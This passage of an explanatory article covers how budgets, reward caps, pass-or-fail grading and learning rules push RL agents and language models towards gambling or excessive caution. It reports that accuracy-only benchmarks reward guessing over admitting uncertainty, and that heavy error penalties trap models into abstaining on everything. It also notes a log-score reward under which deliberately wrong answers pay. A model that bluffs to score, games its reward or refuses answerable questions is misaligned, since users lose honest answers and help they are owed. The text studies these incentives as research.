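If a surviving agent's value didn't depend on its budget, this condition would reduce to β × v ≥ ε, as in the walking example without discounting. The extra term accounts for the possibility that a risky action leaves a surviving agent with a larger budget.

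The paper argues that this condition eventually holds as the horizon grows, because v_max keeps rising while the gap between v_max and v_min need not rise as fast. That argument depends on the agent being able to recover from a low budget. The assistant can always recover, because asking questions adds 1 to its budget each round without risk, so a low budget only delays it. If every action carried a risk of ruin at low budgets, the gap could grow in proportion to the horizon, and the condition might never hold.

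The safest action for the next round can be a poor choice for the whole run. Suppose an agent has a budget of 3 and its only safe action reduces the budget by 1. Taking that action ensures the agent survives the next round, but repeating it uses up the budget in the third. The agent can last longer only by taking a gamble that may bring in a large sum, as a forager facing starvation might. A second theorem therefore uses the probability of surviving all the remaining rounds. An agent that maximises this probability may take large risks early.

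The condition for gambling uses a different quantity, G, the average reward of an action with every loss counted as zero. For the extreme answer G is 9.5, and for the moderate answer it is 9. If p is an action's probability of avoiding a loss and the budget is small enough for any loss to be fatal, the agent prefers the action with the highest G to an alternative if

G(gamble) − G(alternative) ≥ v_max × p(alternative) − v_min × p(gamble) + b

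In the last round there is no future value, so the condition is just that the difference in G is at least b. This guarantee is conservative. It covers the assistant's preference for the extreme answer only at budgets up to 0.5, while direct calculation shows that the preference holds up to 50.

The paper defines a risk-seeking agent as one that picks the action with the highest G. This differs from the usual definition and gives strange results in some cases. For example, a sure 10 has a higher G than an even chance of winning or losing 12, so an agent that takes the sure 10 counts as risk-seeking. The paper acknowledges that its categories overlap. Its theorem is correct about when an agent disregards the size of its losses, but such an agent isn't always risk-seeking in the usual sense.

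### When someone else pays the rest of the loss

Limited liability does no harm if nobody bears the losses beyond the agent's budget, but those losses often fall on the person the agent acts for, whom economists call the principal.

Suppose the principal in the three-round coin game must pay any debt. The agent's best plan is to flip the golden coin, flip it again after a win, and flip it a third time if the second flip loses. This plan is worth 6.875 to the agent. But it has a 62.5% chance of ending with a debt of 9, so the principal can expect only 1.25, compared with 4 from three silver coins.

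Increasing the penalty for the bad outcome doesn't help once the loss exceeds the budget. If the designer raises the penalty for a very dissatisfied user from 100 to 1,000, an assistant with a budget of 10 still loses only 10, and the extreme answer is still worth 9.

This argument assumes that the agent's reward is clipped along with its budget, which fairly describes a trading program judged by its final balance. But a standard learning algorithm doesn't limit the reward for the last step in this way, and a designer who controls the reward can subtract the whole loss, just as a termination penalty lowers a walking robot's reward when it falls. If the coin game subtracted the full 10, then over three rounds silver first would be worth 4 and gold first would be worth 2, so the agent would have no reason to gamble. An assistant given the full penalty would still be overcautious in long conversations,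 because survival would still be valuable.

Where clipping can't be avoided, Jarne Ornia and colleagues recommend adding a bonus to the outcomes of an alternative action. They prove that if this action shares no possible outcomes with the one that risks harm, a large enough bonus makes the agent choose it and so rules out the harmful outcome. In the assistant's last round with a budget of 10, a bonus of more than 8 for a neutral reaction is enough, because asking for more detail then yields a reward of more than 9. A bonus for satisfied users would not help, since the extreme answer satisfies users more often than the moderate one.

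The bonus can leave the principal worse off. In the example, it moves the assistant from the extreme answer, worth 4.5 to the principal on average even with the full loss of 100 included, to an action worth 1. The change benefits the principal only if the true loss from a very dissatisfied user is more than 170. The authors have such cases in mind, where the damage continues after the conversation ends.

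They also conclude that without the option of asking for detail, no change to the rewards could guarantee that a low-budget assistant avoids the worst outcome. This is too strong. The moderate answer can produce mild dissatisfaction and the extreme answer can't, so a designer could make the moderate answer more attractive by rewarding mild dissatisfaction. If that outcome earned a reward of +1 instead of −20, the moderate answer would be worth 9.1 in the last round, compared with 9 for the extreme answer. Few designers would want to train an assistant that way, so the practical difficulty remains.

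A longer planning horizon can also discourage an agent from gambling. By one estimate, the number of extra rounds needed is roughly proportional to the agent's current value divided by the safer action's survival advantage. The coin game needs only nine rounds in total. The assistant may need well over a hundred, and with a horizon that long it asks vague questions.

### When the odds are unknown

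All these results describe an agent that knows every probability and calculates the best plan. A reinforcement learning agent has to learn the probabilities by trying actions, which can use up its budget.

Researchers study this problem as the survival bandit, on which Jarne Ornia and colleagues based their model. In an ordinary multi-armed bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs and must balance trying them out against using the one that looks best. In *Open Problem* (2019), Perotto and colleagues added a budget that rises and falls with the payoffs, and asked what a good strategy would be if the process ends when the budget runs out. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama gave an answer in *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022). One of their examples is a medical trial that an ethics committee will stop if the total harm to patients passes a limit.

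The usual measure of success is regret, which is how much less reward an agent collects than one that knew the best option from the start. In an ordinary bandit problem, good strategies make regret per round shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows. Riou and colleagues prove that no strategy can do this in the survival version.

Suppose an agent chooses between two options that each win or lose 1 per round, one winning with probability 60% and the other with probability 40%. If the agent starts with 3 and always uses the better option, it has about a 30% chance of eventually going broke. If it tries the worse option just once, on the first round, the chance rises to about 35%. An agent that goes broke loses everything it would have earned afterwards, so the expected loss from that single experiment grows with the length of the run.

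Riou and colleagues therefore aim for a strategy that nobody can improve for one set of payoffs without making it worse for another. They conclude that a successful agent has to favor promising options from the first rounds, explore once it has built up a reserve, and then go back to using the best option. Such an agent would look risk-averse early on because it doesn't yet know the payoffs.

Training in simulation avoids much of this problem, because the agent gets a new budget after each ruin and can learn from thousands of ruins. To learn the policies described above, it still needs to observe its budget and, like the agent in the traffic queue, the time remaining. Jarne Ornia and colleagues say that their theory leaves out learning, imperfect rationality and multiple resources, among other things. They got their numerical results by calculating optimal policies, so the results don't establish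 that a trained agent would find those policies.

### Firms close to bankruptcy

Economists have studied the same incentives in companies for decades. A gambler who makes fair bets and can never stake more than they own has at most a 1/r chance of multiplying their money by r before going broke. *With Leverage, the Gambler is Not the One Who Gets Ruined* (2026) proves that borrowing raises this limit to r^(−1/L) for a company that can bet up to L times its own money. With twenty-fold leverage, the maximum chance of doubling the money rises from 50% to about 97%. Because the bets are still fair, the company's expected gain comes at the lenders' expense.

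Limiting the stakes would also remove the incentive from the coin game. If an agent with a budget of 1 could win or lose only 1 on the golden coin, clipping would never apply, and the silver coin would always be better.

The closest economic parallel to the three regimes is the model of a bank in *Bank Capital and Risk-Taking* (Milne and Whalley, 1998). Earlier single-period models predicted that a bank with guaranteed deposits would always take as much risk as possible, because shareholders keep the gains and the guarantor covers the losses. Those models included limited liability but gave survival no value. Milne and Whalley added future profits, which shareholders lose if a regulator closes the bank. In their model, the bank chooses how variable its return is but cannot change the average. The regulator inspects the bank at random times and closes it if its capital is below a minimum.

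A bank with capital below the minimum chooses the most variable returns because it needs to recover before the next inspection, while a bank somewhat above the minimum chooses the least variable returns to protect its future profits. Once capital reaches the bank's own target, shareholders value an extra unit kept in the bank as much as a unit paid out to them, so the value of capital no longer has the curvature that made the bank cautious.

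Milne and Whalley also found that raising the minimum has little lasting effect, because the bank builds up the same safety margin above the new level. More frequent inspections work better. With continuous inspection, the regulator closes the bank the moment it reaches the minimum, so the bank can never gamble while below it.

The horizon has a similar effect on fund managers. Some hedge funds pay their managers a share of profits only when the fund passes its previous peak, known as the high-water mark, so managers share in gains but not in losses. Panageas and Westerfield (2009), in *High-water marks*, showed that a risk-neutral manager paid this way with no fixed end date puts a constant fraction of the fund into risky assets, as a risk-averse investor would. The incentive to gamble comes from combining this kind of pay with a finite horizon.

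Real distressed banks mostly don't behave like the coin-game agent in its last round. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019), in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, examined American banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, two periods that included financial crises. Distressed banks slowed their lending, issued new shares, cut dividends and lowered the interest they offered depositors. They reduced debt to a similar extent in both periods, although the regulations differed considerably.

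Some banks may still gamble after a sudden fall in profitability. *Which Banks Recover from Large Adverse Shocks?* followed 110 Italian banks after such falls, and about a third recovered. The banks that recovered managed their riskiest clients more aggressively, and some cut off credit to them. Other banks kept lending to such clients, which Bonaccorsi di Patti and Kashyap interpret as a possible gamble on recovery.

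These findings are consistent with the theory, which predicts caution for a weakened bank that still expects a long future. An average over all distressed banks could also hide a few that gamble just before closure. But regulators also restrain banks, as do managers who fear for their jobs, so the data can't show that the value of future profits makes banks careful.

### Language models and the coin game

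Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave the coin game to five language models, with a starting budget of $1, and asked each for its first move. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answer directly.

When instructed to compute for as long as necessary in the three-round game, all three reasoning models chose the golden coin and the other two models chose silver. When instructed to answer quickly and intuitively, the reasoning models also chose silver. In the ten-round game, all five models chose silver.

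The paper describes the test as qualitative and claims no statistical significance. Only the three-round game tests planning, because in the ten-round game a model would also choose silver if it just compared the averages for a single flip, 1 against 0. For three rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the full backward induction and got 6.875 against 6.5. For ten rounds, it still made the right choice, although it counted the whole $10 loss against a budget of $1 and valued gambling first at an extra $4.50 instead of the correct $9.

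The prompt is also ambiguous because it specifies that play stops when the money runs out, but not whether the player's debt is cancelled. Responses from both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the balance after a losing flip as −$9. If the debt counts, silver is the correct first move in the three-round game as well.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues interpret the fast answers as a sign that limited reasoning makes models implicitly risk-averse. But a model that compared the two averages would give the same answers without being risk-averse. Separating these explanations would require a game in which the golden coin has a better average than the silver one, but silver is still the best first move. A model that compared averages would then choose gold, and a risk-averse one would choose silver.

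## Targets, caps and pass-or-fail rewards

An agent with plenty of resources and no risk of an early ending can still gamble or play safe if its reward isn't proportional to the points it collects. Suppose an agent has 6 points and one move left. It can take a sure 3 points, or a gamble that gives 6 points with probability 40% and otherwise nothing. The better choice depends on how the designer converts the final score into reward:

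| Reward | Expected reward, sure 3 | Expected reward, gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for finishing with at least 10 | 0 | 0.4 | gamble |
| 1 for finishing with at least 8 | 1 | 0.4 | sure 3 |
| 1 for every point | 9 | 8.4 | sure 3 |

With a target of 10, the agent gambles and gives up 0.6 points on average, because finishing on 9 earns no more reward than finishing on 6. With a target of 8, the sure 3 points guarantee success, so the agent would refuse even a 99% chance of 100 points. An agent therefore has a reason to seek variability when it needs luck to reach its target, and to avoid it when it is on course. Foraging theory applies the same argument to normally distributed food supplies.

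Extra moves can remove the need to gamble. With two moves left and a target of 10, an agent on 6 takes the sure 3 twice and finishes on 12. If it had started from 0, it would have to win both gambles, which has a 16% chance of happening.

Designers can also reward each point and add a bonus for reaching a target. With a target of 10, the gamble then earns an average of 2.4 points plus 40% of the bonus, so the agent gambles if the bonus is worth more than 1.5 points.

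Lester Dubins and Leonard Jimmie Savage developed a general theory of gambling towards a goal in *How to Gamble if You Must* (1965). Suppose a gambler has 20 coins, wants 40, and wins each even-money bet with probability 40%. Betting all 20 coins at once succeeds 40% of the time. Betting one coin at a time until reaching 40 or going broke succeeds only 0.03% of the time, because losses almost always outweigh wins over a long series of small bets. Bold play means staking everything, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. No strategy has a better chance of success in a game like this one, although Dubins showed that others can do equally well.

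If the target stays the same but the gambler wins 60% of bets, small stakes become better than large ones. Bold play then succeeds 60% of the time, and single-coin bets succeed 99.97% of the time. The better stake size therefore depends on the odds.

### Caps and clipping

A cap is a level above which extra points earn no more reward. It makes an agent cautious near the cap, because bad luck can still reduce its reward while good luck can add little.

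The best-known example comes from DQN, the algorithm that learned to play Atari video games. Its designers clipped every reward to between −1 and +1. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that scores differ greatly between games, and clipping made it easier to find one learning rate that worked for all of them. But clipping also makes a reward of 100 points count the same as a reward of 1. The agent therefore prefers a sure 1 point to an even chance of 100 points or nothing, because the gamble is worth only 0.5 after clipping.

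The lower limit has the opposite effect. A loss of 100 counts as a loss of 1, so the agent accepts a gamble with a 60% chance of gaining 1 and a 40% chance of losing 100. Its expected value is −39.4 before clipping and +0.2 after. The agent ignores the size of the loss, as it would if its budget were nearly exhausted.

Clipping applies to each step separately, so a hundred rewards of 1 still count as 100. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) points out that clipping makes the agent maximise how often it scores instead of how much, which works well in Atari but not in general. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) attributes the good results to the design of many Atari games, where frequent scoring and high scores go together. It names Bowling and Skiing as games that clipping can make impossible to solve.

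Later methods keep the full rewards. One, Pop-Art, shifts and rescales the learning targets to a mean of zero and a variance of one, then adjusts the network's last layer to preserve its predictions. Normalizing the targets this way does not change the agent's preferences between gambles.

A more common method passes the targets through a squashing function that grows roughly like a square root. This can bring back some of the caution. If an action gives a reward of 0 or 100 with equal probability, a network that learns the average of the squashed outcomes estimates the action's value at about 30 after unsquashing, although the true average is 50.

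### Logarithmic rewards

A logarithmic reward keeps rising, but more and more slowly. If an agent's reward is the logarithm of the money it has at the end, doubling its money adds the same reward whether it starts with 10 coins or 10,000. An agent with 100 coins is indifferent to an even chance of doubling or halving its money, although the gamble would leave it with 125 on average. It values an even chance of gaining or losing 50 coins the same as a certain loss of about 13. It refuses any gamble that might leave it with nothing, however large the possible gain, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

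This reward also controls how much the agent bets. When offered an even-money bet that it wins 60% of the time, the agent stakes 20% of its money each round, while an agent whose reward is proportional to money stakes everything. After ten rounds, the agent that stakes everything has 6.2 times its starting money on average, but it has a 99.4% chance of having nothing. The agent that stakes 20% has about 1.5 times its starting money on average and can't go broke.

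Rewarding the change in log money at each step produces the same risk attitude as rewarding the log of final money, because without discounting the changes add up to that log minus a constant. Taking the logarithm of each step's earnings instead makes the agent favor many small gains over a few large ones, like the clipped Atari agent. If the reward is log(1 + earnings), ten steps that each earn 1 give a total of 6.9, and a single step that earns 10 gives 2.4.

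### Why pass-or-fail grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that under this rule abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. For example, a guess at a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point that abstaining would forgo. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for an answer with factual errors.

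A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention scores 0, a model with probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)L from answering. This is positive only if

p > L/(1 + L)

The threshold for answering is 50% confidence when the penalty for an error is 1, 75% when it is 3 and 90% when it is 9. Giving 75% credit for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, has the same effect as a penalty of 3. The two scales differ only by a constant and a positive multiplier, which don't change the best choice here because each question is an episode of fixed length.

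OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |

o4-mini ranks first on accuracy alone, but the other model ranks first if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 points. With a penalty of 1 point, both models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

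*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the research, repeated the comparison with new runs. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly under the usual instructions and 21.8% when told never to abstain. For o4-mini, the figures were 20.6% and 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy than o4-mini under the usual instructions was therefore due to abstaining rather than to a lack of knowledge.

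The 2026 paper also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, but raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each wrong answer was penalized by 1 point. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern. Developers would therefore reject the change if they chose between versions by accuracy but adopt it if they counted errors.

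### Training models to abstain

Those comparisons are about scoring finished models. Other researchers have changed the training reward itself. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models with two versions of the reward. The first gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The second gave 0 for an abstention. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with access to retrieved documents and averaged over four sets of questions:

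| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Abstention scored as wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Abstention scored 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The first reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention. The second reduced accuracy by about 8 percentage points and the error rate by 29.

The difference comes from the training algorithm, GRPO, which samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one sample abstains and the other is wrong, the first reward gives both −1, and the model learns nothing from the pair. The second gives the abstention 0 and the wrong answer −1, so the model becomes more likely to abstain. If the group also contains a correct answer, abstaining can score below the average and become less likely.

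Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained separate copies of a small model with different penalties for wrong answers and tested them on competition mathematics problems. With no penalty, 11.4% of answers were wrong and the model almost never abstained. A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers to 6.25%, with 87.6% still correct. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of problems and got only about 63% right. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 therefore lost roughly seven correct answers for each error avoided, which is worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth more than about seven correct answers.

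Large penalties can also stop learning. On logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles for a period, then recovered and abstained on about 10%. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything. The threshold for a penalty of 20 is about 95%, and a model that hasn't yet learned to solve the puzzles rarely has that high a chance of success. Once it always abstains, every sample scores 0 and it has no successful answers to learn from. The walking robot that stood still to protect its survival bonus was stuck for a similar reason.

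Smaller penalties can cause the same problem. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" that arises with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. Early in training, most of the groups that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the model learns to abstain before it has found correct answers.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

A model that calculated expected scores could adjust to any penalty stated in its instructions, without separate training for each. Current evidence suggests models do this poorly. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

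The four models in the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues did respond to the stated stakes, abstaining more at higher thresholds in every case but one. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero on SimpleQA when they answered without the consistency check. The two studies used different models and questions, and SimpleQA's obscure facts may make uncertainty easier to recognise than the school arithmetic and exam questions that Mohamadi and colleagues used.

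A high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is applying the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the average rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it.

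One possible explanation is that the models can't judge their own chances of being right. Moon tested this by giving them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asking whether to submit it. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037. So these models failed even when they only had to compare two numbers in the prompt, and knowing their own accuracy better wouldn't have been enough. The result may not extend to larger models.

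Training on stated thresholds hasn't reliably fixed this. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew a random threshold for each training question, put it in the prompt and set the penalty to match. The trained model's refusals hardly depended on the threshold, and it refused too often even when errors carried no penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues also tried a single model with the penalty in its prompt. It responded to the penalty in the right direction, but weakly, and did worse than models trained separately for each penalty.

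### Rewards for stating the right confidence

Wu and colleagues had more success by asking the model for its answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. Software can then compare c with any threshold, so the model doesn't need to know the threshold. To derive a reward for c, they averaged the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1, assuming that the system answers whenever c is at least the threshold. After rescaling, the average is

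- 2c − c² for a correct answer
- −c² for a wrong one

If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is 2pc − c², which is highest when the stated confidence c equals p. A model that is right 70% of the time therefore gets the highest expected reward by stating 70%, which yields 0.49 on average, compared with 0.40 for stating 100%.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reward in another form. The model gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between its stated confidence and that 1 or 0. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its accuracy was 62.1%, against 63.0% for a model trained with an ordinary pass-or-fail reward. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03 instead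 of 0.37. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21, against 0.46 for the pass-or-fail model.

When the model states the confidence that maximizes its expected reward, that reward is p², so it still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Because p² is convex, the reward also favors methods that reveal whether they have worked. Suppose two ways of solving a problem each succeed half the time. One leaves the model 50% confident every time and earns 0.25 on average. The other includes a check that shows whether the answer is right, and earns 0.5 on average.

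Damani and colleagues warn that some other ways of scoring confidence would undermine accuracy. If the designer replaces the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another standard measure, a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right averages about −0.31. By this calculation, a deliberately wrong answer gets a higher average reward whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

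A separate program can also decide which answers to release. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared this approach with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. Their reinforcement learning runs gave no consistent improvement. With a trained selector, the model answered 30.9% of trivia questions and got 14.5% of those wrong, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% with a simpler filter based on the model's own confidence. On a second set of questions, the selector beat the filter but scored below a system that always abstained.

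### Rewards for the best of several attempts

Unlike abstention rewards, rewards for the best of several attempts don't penalize most errors. They suit tasks such as programming, where a model can try several times and automatic tests can pick out an attempt that works. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For tasks with graded scores, the equivalent is max@k, the expected score of the best of k attempts.

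Suppose one policy scores 0 or 9 with equal probability and another always scores 5. The first averages 4.5, so an agent trained on average score prefers the second. With four independent attempts, the first policy gets at least one 9 with probability 15/16, and its best score averages about 8.4, while the second policy's best score is still 5. This gain depends on the attempts being different, because if the first policy repeated its first attempt four times, its best score would average 4.5 again.

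For pass-or-fail tasks, an attempt that succeeds with probability p gives

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, rises more slowly as the success rate of a single attempt, p, increases. Training on it therefore favors moderate success on many problems over near-certain success on a few. Suppose two models are each right on half of their attempts at a pair of problems. A model that always solves one problem and never solves the other has an average pass@4 of 50%, while a model that solves each problem half the time has 94%. The objective is therefore risk-averse in the success rate across problems, although it is risk-seeking in the score of a single attempt.

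The slope of the curve gives the value of a small improvement on a problem. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that the choice of training algorithm also bends this curve. REINFORCE, the simplest method, maximises p itself, and GRPO maximises something close to arcsin √p. The slopes are:

| Current success rate | REINFORCE | GRPO (approximate) | pass@4 |
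|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.67 | 2.92 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.67 | 0.004 |

Training on pass@4 gives almost no weight to problems the model already solves 90% of the time, while GRPO gives them as much weight as problems the model solves 10% of the time.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) concludes that training on the best of a set of attempts keeps a model's outputs diverse, and that this diversity helps it solve more problems. *POPE* (2026) considers the method as a remedy for a common failure, in which further training on problems the model can already solve makes it solve harder ones less often. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) adds an estimate of the max@k learning signal that averages zero, which is meant to make training more stable.

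These methods still need an occasional success. With pass-or-fail rewards, if every sampled attempt at a problem fails, the best of them scores 0 and the model has nothing to learn from, however large k is.

Exponential utility, the built-in risk attitude described earlier, offers a more gradual adjustment. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this kind of objective, which moves from the average reward towards the maximum as β increases. In the example above, the variable policy's certainty equivalent rises above the steady 5 when β reaches about 0.05, and is 8.3 at β = 1.

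Whether such training helps the user depends on how many attempts the user gets and whether anything can identify the best one. A single attempt from the variable policy scores 4.5 on average, half a point less than one from the steady policy.

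## Risk attitudes that come from the learning process

An agent can prefer a sure thing or a gamble even when neither is better for its task. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a certain reward of 1 and a coin flip that gives a reward of 0 or 2, with no budget, target or early ending. Both options average 1, so an optimal policy can choose either. But a learning agent doesn't know the odds, so it acts on estimates, and the way it collects and updates them can favor one option for as long as it keeps learning.

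### Giving up after bad luck

A learner soon discovers when it has overestimated an option, because it keeps choosing it. But if it underestimates an option, it stops choosing it and gets no evidence that would correct the estimate. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the resulting bias against risky and unfamiliar options the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either.

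The simplest case is a learner that remembers only the result of its last coin flip. On 90% of trials it picks whichever option looks better, and on the other 10% it explores by picking at random. It therefore flips again with probability 95% if the last flip paid 2, and with probability 5% if it paid 0.

A good memory turns bad when the learner takes the gamble and loses, which has probability 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 per trial. A bad memory turns good when the learner takes the gamble and wins, which has probability 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. In the long run the two changes are equally frequent, so the learner has a good memory on 5% of trials and a bad one on 95%. It therefore takes the gamble on 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of trials.

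If the coin paid 0 or 3, this learner would still flip it on 9.5% of trials and earn about 1.05 per trial, while a learner that knew the odds and explored equally often would earn 1.48. The coin would have to win 95% of the time for the learner to flip it half the time. But if the learner saw how the coin landed on every trial, even when it took the sure 1, the original coin would look better half the time and the bias would disappear.

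A longer memory helps, but only partly. Suppose the learner averages all the flips it has ever made. While the average is above 1, it flips on 95% of trials, and the average soon changes. While the average is below 1, it flips on only 5% of trials, so a bad average lasts much longer. These are the long-run shares of trials on which each learner takes the gamble:

| Exploration | Remembers the last flip | Averages all flips |
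|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 7% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 22% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 43% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

The learner that averages all flips uses a standard algorithm called ε-greedy, where ε is the exploration rate. Designers often reduce ε over time so that the agent makes fewer random choices as it learns. In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) prove that if ε shrinks towards zero slowly enough for the agent to keep trying every option, the probability of choosing the sure option approaches 100%. The proof covers choices between a sure option and gambles with the same average and symmetric outcomes, but they also found risk aversion in simulations with asymmetric outcomes.

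More data therefore strengthens the preference when the averages are equal, although the preference does not lower the agent's average reward in that case. When the gamble has the better average, the same algorithm eventually learns to take it. Haupt and Narayanan found that this can take a long time in a simulation with a sure 0 and a gamble that paid between −1 and 1.2. They warn that a lender using such an algorithm could keep refusing applicants with varied credit histories who are more likely to repay, because a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

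The first of the two corrections tested gives more weight to results from actions the algorithm was unlikely to choose, by dividing each result by the square root of the probability of choosing that action. In the coin example, with payoffs measured relative to the sure 1, this multiplies a result by about 4.5 when the coin looks bad and by about 1.03 when it looks good. The larger updates make up for the rarer flips, and the learner becomes risk-neutral. Dividing by the probability itself, the usual way to remove bias from an estimate, overcorrects and makes the learner risk-seeking. The square-root method needs plenty of exploration, and it failed in a simulation with a third, worse option.

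The second correction adds a bonus to the estimate of any option the learner has rarely tried. An option the learner abandoned after bad luck then looks better over time, until the learner tries it again. With a large enough bonus, this correction works for any number of options.

Denrell and March point out that slower or less precise learning also reduces the bias, because a single bad result then has less influence. But the learner also takes longer to abandon options that really are bad. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners that still try a bad-looking option but take smaller samples of it.

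Fast learning can be worth this side effect. Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002), in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, simulated bees whose small neural networks learned which color of flower to land on. In each generation, one color held 0.7 microlitres of nectar in every flower, and the other held 1 microlitre in a fifth of its flowers and nothing in the rest. The colors swapped contents partway through each bee's life, so a bee had to learn quickly to do well. Over 500 generations of 100 bees, a genetic algorithm bred the bees that collected the most nectar.

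Five of the ten runs produced bees that learned from reward. In new tests these bees were risk-averse, although their networks registered nectar in proportion to its amount. Bees that had evolved without variable flowers were also risk-averse, so the aversion was not an adaptation to risk. Niv and colleagues conclude that it follows from efficient learning itself. Some biologists, including Buchkremer and Reinhold in *The emergence of variance-sensitivity with successful decision rules* (2010), explain real animals' preferences in a similar way.

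### Learning more from bad surprises than from good ones

A second cause works even when the learner sees every result. Most reinforcement learning algorithms move an estimate V part of the way towards each new reward R. The fraction of the gap that they close is the learning rate. Suppose the learner uses a rate a when the reward is better than expected and a rate b when it is worse:

- if R is above V, V increases by a × (R − V)
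- if R is below V, V decreases by b × (V − R)

For the coin flip that pays 0 or 2, a win raises V by a(2 − V) and a loss lowers it by bV. Each happens half the time, so V stops drifting when the two changes are equal:

a(2 − V) = bV

V = 2a / (a + b)

Suppose a learner estimates the value V of a fair coin flip that pays 2 or 0, using learning rate a when the result is better than expected and b when it is worse. If the rates are equal, V settles around 1, the true average. If b is twice a, V settles around 0.67, so the learner prefers a sure 0.7 to the coin flip. This can also be read as a distorted probability, because the learner values the flip as if it won one time in three. If a is twice b, V settles around 1.33 and the learner is risk-seeking.

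More data doesn't remove this bias, because V settles at the wrong value. Exploring or seeing the results of untaken gambles doesn't remove it either. Designers can use the rule to build in a risk attitude. Delétang and colleagues describe a version from 2002 with learning rates proportional to 1 − κ for good surprises and 1 + κ for bad ones, which gives the coin a value of exactly 1 − κ. Shen and colleagues treat such rules as applying a utility function to the surprise instead of the reward, and prove that a form of Q-learning built this way converges.

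In *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, Homma and Takezawa (2024) simulated natural selection to test whether it would produce unequal learning rates for good and bad surprises. The agents chose repeatedly between a more variable and a less variable option, and they inherited both rates and a setting for how randomly they chose. When the less variable option had the higher average reward, the rate for bad surprises rose to between 0.63 and 0.93, while the rate for good surprises stayed near its starting value of 0.5. When the more variable option had the higher average reward, the rate for bad surprises usually fell below 0.25.

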